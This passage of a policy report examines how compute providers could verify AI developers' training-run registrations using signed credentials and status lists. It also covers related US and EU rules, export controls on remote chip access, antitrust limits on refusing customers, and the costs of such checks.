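| Model or run identifier | A long random code | The code given with the order |
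| Compute ceiling | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP across all providers | The most compute the order could supply |
| Dates | 1 March to 31 May 2027 | The rental period |
| Status | Active | The regulator's latest status information |
| Signature | The regulator's | The regulator's published key |

The ceiling is a limit that the developer agrees not to exceed without amending the record. It can be a round number somewhat above the planned amount, which leaves room for changes and hides the exact plan from competitors.

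Regulators would have to decide which operations count towards a model's training compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several hard cases. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether that compute counts towards the second model's total. Training runs also often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some of the work is repeated.

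The provider could simply count every operation its chips perform under the run's identifier. The total would overstate the compute used to produce the finished model, but the provider could calculate it from its own records without asking what each job was for.

### How signatures and cancellation work

The regulator has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a record, it uses software to produce a signature from the private key and the record's exact contents. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the record. If a customer changes the ceiling in the record from 1.2 to 9.2, the check fails.

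A valid signature doesn't prove that the developer told the regulator the truth, or that the person presenting the credential works for the developer. To stop someone from using a copied credential, the regulator can include the developer's public key in it. The provider then sends the customer a fresh random number to sign, and only someone with the developer's private key can produce a valid signature. The system also depends on the regulator guarding its own private key, because a thief could use it to forge credentials.

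The signature stays valid after the regulator withdraws the registration, so the provider also needs to check the registration's current status. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes a method in which each credential contains a position in a list of ones and zeros that the issuer signs and publishes. The value at that position is one if the issuer has cancelled the credential and zero otherwise. The list has at least 131,072 positions, but it compresses to a few hundred bytes when nearly all of them are zeros.

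Under this standard, a regulator can *suspend* a credential temporarily or *revoke* it permanently. The provider can download the list of credential statuses, or the customer can supply a signed copy. A customer's copy saves the provider from contacting the regulator, but a customer whose credential was recently suspended has an incentive to supply an older list that doesn't show the suspension. The provider should therefore download the latest list itself.

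### One order from start to finish

Suppose Alder AI has registered the run in the table, and a company called Alder Systems orders 20,000 Blackwells for 60 days from 1 March. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is below the ceiling. The dates fit too, but the customer's name doesn't match the record.

Alder Systems is a subsidiary of Alder AI that handles purchasing. The provider can confirm the ownership in company records, but this doesn't prove that Alder AI wants these chips for this run. The provider therefore asks Alder AI, through the contact details the regulator holds, to sign a short statement naming the subsidiary, the run and the order. A regulator could make this step unnecessary by letting developers list authorised buyers in the record.

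In April, Alder asks for another 30 days. The extension would raise the total to about 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP, passing the ceiling on 9 May, the 70th day. The provider can agree if Alder amends its record before then. The regulator would issue a new credential with a higher ceiling and could mark the old one as having an update available.

The run could also exceed its ceiling without an extension. If Alder's engineers raised utilisation from 40% to 50%, the cluster would pass 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on day 56. A provider that relied only on its pre-sale calculation would miss this.

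Suppose that on day 40 the regulator discovers that Alder concealed who owns it. The regulator suspends the registration while it investigates and later revokes it. If the provider checks the status every day, the cluster could perform at most 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP between the suspension and the next check, less than 2% of the original order. With a weekly check, it could perform up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold.

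The provider should find out why the status changed before it pauses the run, since 20,000 idle chips would cost about $1.4 million a day. Longley and colleagues note that a status applies to the credential and not necessarily to what the credential certifies. An issuer might revoke a credential because someone had compromised its signature, even though the registration was still valid. Their standard lets issuers define status messages, so a regulator could distinguish "replaced" from "under investigation".

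A signed credential can't by itself show whether a developer's orders from several providers together exceed its registered ceiling. If Alder placed the same order with three providers, each would compare 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP with the ceiling and find nothing wrong, although the total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would have to record each order and tell the next provider how much of the ceiling remained, about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP after Alder's first order. This requires querying the regulator directly, so the best system would probably use a credential to establish what the developer registered and a query to keep the running total.

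### Standards that regulators could use

A regulator could issue registrations as *verifiable credentials*, an existing file format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* explains that an issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. Here, these three would be the regulator, the developer and the compute provider. Version 2.0 became an official standard in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

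Verifiable credentials were designed partly to protect privacy. In many older login systems, a central company can see every service a person visits, whereas the holder of a verifiable credential can present proof without the issuer finding out. This is clearly an improvement for someone showing a driving licence at a bar, but less clearly one for AI registration, because the regulator may want to know who is ordering thousands of chips.

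W3C's draft standard *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) explains that after checking that a credential is authentic and current, a verifier still applies its own rules before relying on the contents. For compute, those rules would cover the customer's identity, the dates and the size of the order. Governments would have to write them, along with a common definition of the compute ceiling, because a general file format doesn't specify either.

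*Legal entity identifiers*, the 20-character codes that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart, could help with company names. A free public database links each code to a company's official name and address, and to its parent if the company has reported one. A provider could use the database to connect Alder Systems to Alder AI. However, the codes don't identify training runs, and a new company may not have one.

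The EU is also working on a *European Business Wallet*, a digital tool that companies would use to store official documents and present them to authorities or each other. Under the Council of the European Union's version, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a company could receive signed attestations and choose which parts to disclose. Alder, for example, could show its status and ceiling while keeping the rest of its notice private. The proposal would build on existing EU rules on public permits and licences, and would let an attestation confirm a company's legal entity identifier.

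Companies based outside the EU could also have a wallet, though only one official identity each. This matters because many large AI developers are American. Public bodies, including EU institutions, would have to let companies use the wallet to submit legally required documents. The AI Office would therefore presumably have to accept notices through it, and the wallet's registered delivery service could give developers reliable proof that a notice had arrived. The Commission would still have to decide to issue signed attestations that developers had submitted their notices.

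The wallet is not yet law. National governments agreed their position in June 2026, and negotiators were aiming for a final deal by the end of the year (MLex, *EU governments back European business wallets, paving way for Parliament talks*, 2026). EU lawmakers approved their own draft in September (MLex, *European Business Wallets plan gets first Parliament approval*, 2026). Under the Council's text, most of the rules would apply one year after the last of the detailed technical rules, and public bodies would have two years. Even with a quick deal, companies could hardly rely on the wallet before 2028, or on public bodies accepting it before 2029.

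A simpler step the Commission could take sooner is to issue a PDF with the developer's name, a reference number and the compute estimate, signed with an electronic seal. EU law already recognises these seals, which are digital signatures for organisations. A sealed PDF would be much harder to forge than a screenshot from EU SEND.

### Registering companies or runs

A regulator could register each developer once instead of registering every large run. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best-developed case for regulating companies, although they write about frontier AI rules in general, not checks on compute orders. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

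They argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, although its training compute almost certainly fell below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers also keep adjusting and combining models, so a law has to define when a model counts as new, whereas companies change more slowly. Some risks, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an employee, come from how a company operates and may have little to do with any particular model.

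A company register would make the provider's work easier, because the provider would look up one name and wouldn't have to decide whether an order was for one large run or fifty small ones. But the proof of registration would no longer be tied to any particular order.

A spending threshold would also miss some large runs. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs $83 million on Blackwells, about a twelfth of the $1 billion threshold, so a company that spent little on other research could train one and stay well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too few developers if dangerous abilities spread to models far behind the frontier, but they still think the largest companies would need rules of their own.

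They are less worried that a developer will split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier firms that an attempt would probably be obvious, though less so to a compute provider that saw only one subsidiary's order.

The two kinds of registration work well together. A developer could register its ownership, contacts and authorised buyers once, then add a short entry for each large run with an identifier, a compute ceiling and dates. The developer would do most of the paperwork only once, and the provider could still compare each order with the run's ceiling.

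### Who can see the status

A public list of companies reveals little, because most large AI developers are already well known, but a list of runs would be much more sensitive. If Alder's record were public in January, competitors would know that it planned to start a large run in March and roughly how much compute it would use. McKernon and colleagues warn that publishing details such as training compute could encourage developers to race each other and neglect safety. They also want hardware locations kept confidential, since knowing them could help a thief or saboteur.

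A yes-or-no query discloses less, but if anyone can submit one, a competitor could learn of Alder's registration by entering its name every morning until the answer changed from no to yes. This matters less in McKernon and colleagues' design, where the developer registers a model it is about to release. For runs registered before training, the regulator could require the run's random identifier with each query, so that only companies that had received it from Alder could get an answer.

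The regulator could also keep the ceiling secret from the provider, which may be training competing models. The provider would submit the size of its order, and the regulator would say only whether the order fit within the compute remaining under the ceiling. The regulator could allow only one query per signed order, so that the provider couldn't work out the ceiling by trying different amounts.

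Even a list of ones and zeros can reveal information about developers when it covers only a few. Longley and colleagues' method protects privacy by mixing many credentials together, but BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. If a zero changed to a one, observers would know that the regulator had cancelled a credential and might guess whose. The regulator could limit this risk by giving the list only to compute providers that had signed up to use it.

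## Whether providers may refuse a customer, and whether they would

A law could require every provider to withhold chips from unregistered developers. Without such a law, a provider can make registration a condition of its own contracts. Several providers could also agree to refuse unregistered developers, but competition law might forbid the agreement even if each provider could lawfully have refused alone.

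No government appears to require developers to register a training run before they can rent chips for it. The closest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, depends on where the customer has its headquarters.

### What contracts already allow

A provider can usually turn a customer away for any commercial reason before signing a contract. After signing, it needs a contractual right to suspend or end the service.

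The standard terms of the three largest cloud companies give them broad rights to suspend or end service. Under the terms in force in 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) could suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use posed a security risk or could expose AWS to liability, and could end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Google Cloud could suspend a service if it reasonably believed that the law required it to. Microsoft could suspend a customer for breaking its acceptable use policy, which prohibited unlawful uses of its online services. None of the three required customers to show that they had registered a training run.

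Whether a missing registration makes the use of the chips unlawful depends on how the legislature worded the duty to register. From January 2027, New York will forbid large developers to "develop" a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file, so a developer without one would be using the chips for something the law prohibits. The EU's AI Act requires a notice but does not prohibit training without one, so a developer there could argue that its use of the chips was lawful and only its paperwork was late. AWS could still end the contract with 30 days' notice, but 100,000 Blackwells can perform 10^26 FLOP in 12 days, so a training run of that size could finish before the notice period ended.

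Courts have given providers some room to use such terms. In January 2021, AWS suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, claiming that AWS had broken the contract and conspired with Twitter, Parler's rival. A federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service, finding that the contract probably allowed an immediate suspension and that Parler had offered very little evidence of a conspiracy.

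Standard terms are a poor guide to the largest orders, because frontier developers negotiate their own contracts. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, told investors before its 2025 stock market listing that nearly all its revenue came from long-term contracts under which customers pay whether or not they use the chips. A provider that borrows billions to build for one customer is unlikely to have promised its lenders a contract that either side can end with a month's notice. The contract therefore has to include the registration condition from the start. The condition should specify the acceptable proof, the deadline, and who pays for idle chips if the provider suspends service.

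### Identity checks, reports and refusals

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require identity checks on customers who rent enough compute to train a model like GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million. The provider would identify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would also monitor each customer's total usage, so that it could run the check before the customer crossed the threshold. One purpose was to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent compute for itself.

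Under this plan, providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The suggested warning signs included unclear funding and a request for far more compute than the leading models needed. A well-known American developer would probably have gone through the identity check without being reported. But Egan and Heim also called the provider a "natural checkpoint" for future rules that apply above a compute threshold, and suggested that it could confirm compliance with mandatory safety standards before giving access. The provider could check a developer's registration at the same point, which would be simpler than confirming compliance with safety standards.

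In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule based on part of this idea in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have covered American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services, but only for their dealings with foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and look into foreign owners holding at least 25% of a customer. They would also have needed procedures for responding when they could not verify an identity, such as extra monitoring or closing the account.

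The draft also required a report when a provider had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024) says the report would have stated the run's expected compute, its start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. Neither the EU's notice nor New York's filing requires those dates.

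The government would have decided which customers to refuse. The rule would have let the Commerce Department prohibit or restrict cloud access for certain foreign persons or places, as the National Law Review notes. A customer would not have lost its account solely because a form was missing.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and no final version is known. The proposed training reports were meant to implement Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has revoked. The proposed identity checks would probably be easier to revive, because they were meant to implement an order that Trump signed in January 2021.

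Allison and Triolo suggested an international arrangement that closely resembles a registration check. Developers would report large runs to their own governments, and American cloud companies would confirm that they had done so. The companies would not routinely send Washington details of foreign training runs, the step most likely to upset allies.

California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It defined a computing cluster much as Executive Order 14110 did. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to:

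- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeat the assessment for later uses;
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

The bill did not require the operator to refuse anyone. But a provider that had carried out these steps would already have asked nearly every question needed for a registration check, and would have been able to shut off the customer's compute.

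### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls on renting out chips have moved from advice to restriction. In May 2025, BIS warned that a cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a customer from a country such as China would use controlled chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In January 2026, BIS began to consider case by case sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

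The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) goes much further. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre abroad starts serving such a company later, its owner or operator may need the licence. Data centres and chip exporters must check their customers' ownership. BIS will consider applications case by case, and exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

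The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A Blackwell has a TPP of about 40,000. About 750 H100s or 300 Blackwells would reach the threshold.

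Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 250 Blackwells to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. The total is 10 million, so this control does not apply. If the customer adds 100 more at a linked data centre, the total rises to 14 million, and the supplier needs a licence.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits largely removes the problem of number formats, because a chip that runs four times as fast in four-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic gets the same score in both. A registration rule could use this method to measure the size of orders, but it should set a different threshold, since 750 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than a year to reach even 10^25 FLOP.

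The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the new rule considerably narrows, but does not abandon, BIS's earlier view that remote access is not an export. The rule regulates remote access through the export or transfer of the chips, and its summary refers to overseas data centres. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas therefore seems to fall outside the rule, as long as the chips never left the United States.

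Data centres that supplied such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of those earlier deals contestable. BIS is taking comments until 19 January, so details such as the threshold could change.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill in Congress, takes a milder approach. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June, and it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. A registration check needs a similar reporting channel, but this one would not cover an American developer that had forgotten to register.

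| Measure | Identity | Report | Refusal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Yes, for very large customers | Yes, for high-risk customers | Yes, where the government denies access | A 2023 proposal |
| January 2024 draft rule | Yes, for foreign customers | Yes, for their large training runs | When the Commerce Department restricts access, and possibly when identity checks fail | Not final |
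| SB 1047 | Yes, for customers with enough compute to train a covered model | Only when the attorney general asks for records | No, but the operator must be able to shut the customer down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Cloud Security Act | Not among its reported provisions | Voluntary | Not among its reported provisions | Introduced in June 2026 |
| November 2026 export rule | Yes, including ownership | Mainly through licence applications | Yes, above the threshold, unless BIS grants a licence | In force |

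### When a refusal could break competition law

American antitrust law gives a company acting alone wide freedom to choose its customers. An agreement between competitors not to supply someone is riskier, because it is a group boycott and the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The arrangement challenged in *Radiant Burners*, a 1961 Supreme Court case, is uncomfortably similar to a registration check. A maker of gas burners claimed that gas companies and rival manufacturers had agreed through a trade association to deny gas to burners without the association's seal of approval. The Court allowed the claim to proceed. In 1941, it had ruled against dress designers who jointly refused to supply shops that sold copied designs, holding that the boycott would have been unlawful even if the copying was illegal. Cloud companies therefore cannot assume that they may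 jointly punish a developer for breaking an AI law.

The Supreme Court has been less strict since 1985, mostly limiting automatic condemnation to boycotts by companies that have market power or control something their competitors need. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of other agreements. Together, the largest cloud companies might well have market power. Allison and Triolo reported in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure.

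An agreement based on a government's register would be easier to defend than one based on a private seal, because rivals do not decide who gets on the register. Providers would still be safer if they agreed only on a common format for proof of registration and each decided separately whether to refuse orders without that proof.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Companies can claim an exemption if the agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. The companies must prove that they meet these tests, and it would be hard to show that safety required a joint refusal when a regulator could have imposed the condition by law.

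A different problem arises when a single provider refuses a developer whose models compete with its own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train models and rent chips to other developers. In the United States, such a refusal is usually lawful unless the provider has a monopoly or is close to gaining one, and even monopolists only occasionally have a duty to supply rivals. Article 102 of the EU treaty restricts dominant companies, but a refusal to supply usually breaches it only if the service is indispensable to the rival, the refusal threatens to eliminate competition from that rival, and the provider has no objective reason for refusing.

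A provider could delay a rival without breaking these rules, for example by approving its own team's run in an hour and spending two weeks questioning the rival's certificate. An early draft of SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination in access. A registration law could similarly require providers to apply the same test to internal teams as to outside customers, and to accept a matching official record within one working day.

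Heim and colleagues expect their broader plan to have a limited effect on competition, because it covers only providers with very large clusters and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That should protect most small companies. But a frontier developer has few possible suppliers, so a joint refusal by them would hurt it more than a boycott would hurt a customer in an ordinary market.

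### How a statute could change the answer

If Congress required providers to refuse unregistered developers, a provider that refused one would be following the law and would not need an agreement with anyone. Similarly, companies are generally not liable under EU competition rules for conduct that legislation forces on them, but they remain liable if the legislation merely encourages them to cooperate.

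Providers could also agree voluntarily to check registrations under government supervision. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its AI survey, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The agreement would have to serve the Act's national defence purposes, and critics would probably dispute that it did, as they did with the proposed reporting rule.

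Egan and Heim recommended that the government at least publish guidance on which customer information competing providers may share under antitrust law. A statute could settle that question and protect a provider from damages if a regulator's mistake led it to suspend a customer in good faith. American banks already have similar protection when they report suspicious transactions.

### What a provider gains and loses by refusing

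At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting out 100,000 Blackwells for 90 days brings in about $650 million. The provider faces little or no penalty under AI laws for supplying an unregistered developer, while a wrongful suspension could lead to a very large damages claim. Refusing is cheaper when chips are scarce, because another customer may take the same capacity within days.

Some providers depend heavily on one customer. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Microsoft reported in early 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog of commercial contracts, and it had held about 27% of OpenAI since October 2025. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. A provider that has invested in its customer would lose revenue and reduce the value of its investment if it stopped that customer's run.

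Concern for their reputation can still lead providers to refuse a customer. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had used its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Two months earlier, Microsoft had cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the company. It restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court.

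These cases show that a large provider will act against a customer when the publicity or legal risk is bad enough. They are weaker evidence that a provider would act over a missing notification, which is less newsworthy, and both customers were much less important to Microsoft than OpenAI is.

Banking history suggests that penalties would influence compute providers more than goodwill would. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. But a heavy, vague duty could lead providers to refuse lawful customers, as when banks dropped lawful money transmitters. A compute rule would therefore need a clear test as well as a fine.

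### What providers have said

Microsoft has made the most far-reaching public proposals. Its 2023 white paper proposed licences for powerful models and data centres, along with "KY3C", short for knowing one's cloud, customers and content. Developers would know which cloud their models ran on, companies would know who used the models for sensitive purposes, and labels would help the public recognise AI-generated content. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the call for know-your-customer rules before a Senate subcommittee that September.

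Industry support was weaker. Allison and Triolo recount that an earlier attempt to write identity rules for cloud customers stalled at the start of the Biden administration amid industry pushback. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but these concerned their own AI work and did not include refusing compute to anyone.

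By 2025, the largest cloud companies were mostly arguing for fewer limits on whom they could serve. Smith urged the Trump administration to loosen a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to many countries, and an Oracle executive attacked the same rule more strongly. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. A company can oppose export caps and still support a registration check, but Microsoft does not appear to have required customers to prove registration before renting its chips, which it could have done without waiting for Congress.

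### Whether the check would tell regulators anything new

Most of the leading developers announce their models, investors and data centres, so regulators already know who they are and can ask a company such as OpenAI directly whether it has filed. Allison and Triolo made a similar point about the draft cloud rule when they wrote that most, if not all, of the important AI companies in Europe and other friendly democracies had already agreed to share information about model training with the US government.

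Egan and Heim reply that large compute purchases can alert officials to companies they have not noticed. In 2024, xAI, then a newcomer, trained its Grok 2 model on 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle, according to its founder, Elon Musk. At 40% utilisation, those chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days, so a check at that threshold would have caught the order. But xAI had just raised $6 billion, so regulators did not need Oracle to tell them about it.

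The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in January 2025 with a model built on its earlier V3. The check would have missed V3's training run because it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and because DeepSeek used 2,048 chips in its own cluster. A wholly unknown company could rent enough chips for a run above 10^26 FLOP, but it would have to raise about $83 million for the compute alone without attracting much notice.

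Late filers are a more convincing reason for the check. A mid-sized developer may not realise that further training has taken its model over the EU's threshold, and a question from its chip supplier could prompt it to file. The check could also help with well-known developers if governments registered individual runs, because officials who know a company's name may still not know when its next run starts or how large it will be. The American rules now in force create no record of individual runs, so a check there would add almost nothing to what is known about the leading companies.

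The direct cost of checking should be small if the threshold stays high. If providers handled 300 large orders a year and spent 20 hours on each at $200 an hour, the total would be $1.2 million, far less than the cost of a single run of 10^26 FLOP. American financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they have to check millions of customers.

Delay could cost far more. If questions about a single order took two weeks to resolve, 20,000 Blackwell GPUs could sit idle, at a cost of about $20 million. A developer that files when it books the chips should rarely have to wait, as long as the regulator answers within a day or so.

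Few developers would move a run abroad to avoid filling in a short form, but more might if the check exposed their plans to a competitor or let a foreign government stop their work. Allison and Triolo found such worries among French AI experts, who warned President Macron that American reporting rules threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance.

The November 2026 rule shows that the United States can attach conditions to its chips even when a foreign company operates them. It could in principle require foreign data centres to check registrations in the same way, which would leave evasive developers fewer places to buy compute. But this would confirm the fears of allies that already dislike depending on American clouds, which seems a serious drawback for a check that would mostly catch late paperwork. It would be better to start with Allison and Triolo's arrangement,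 in which each developer reports to its own government.
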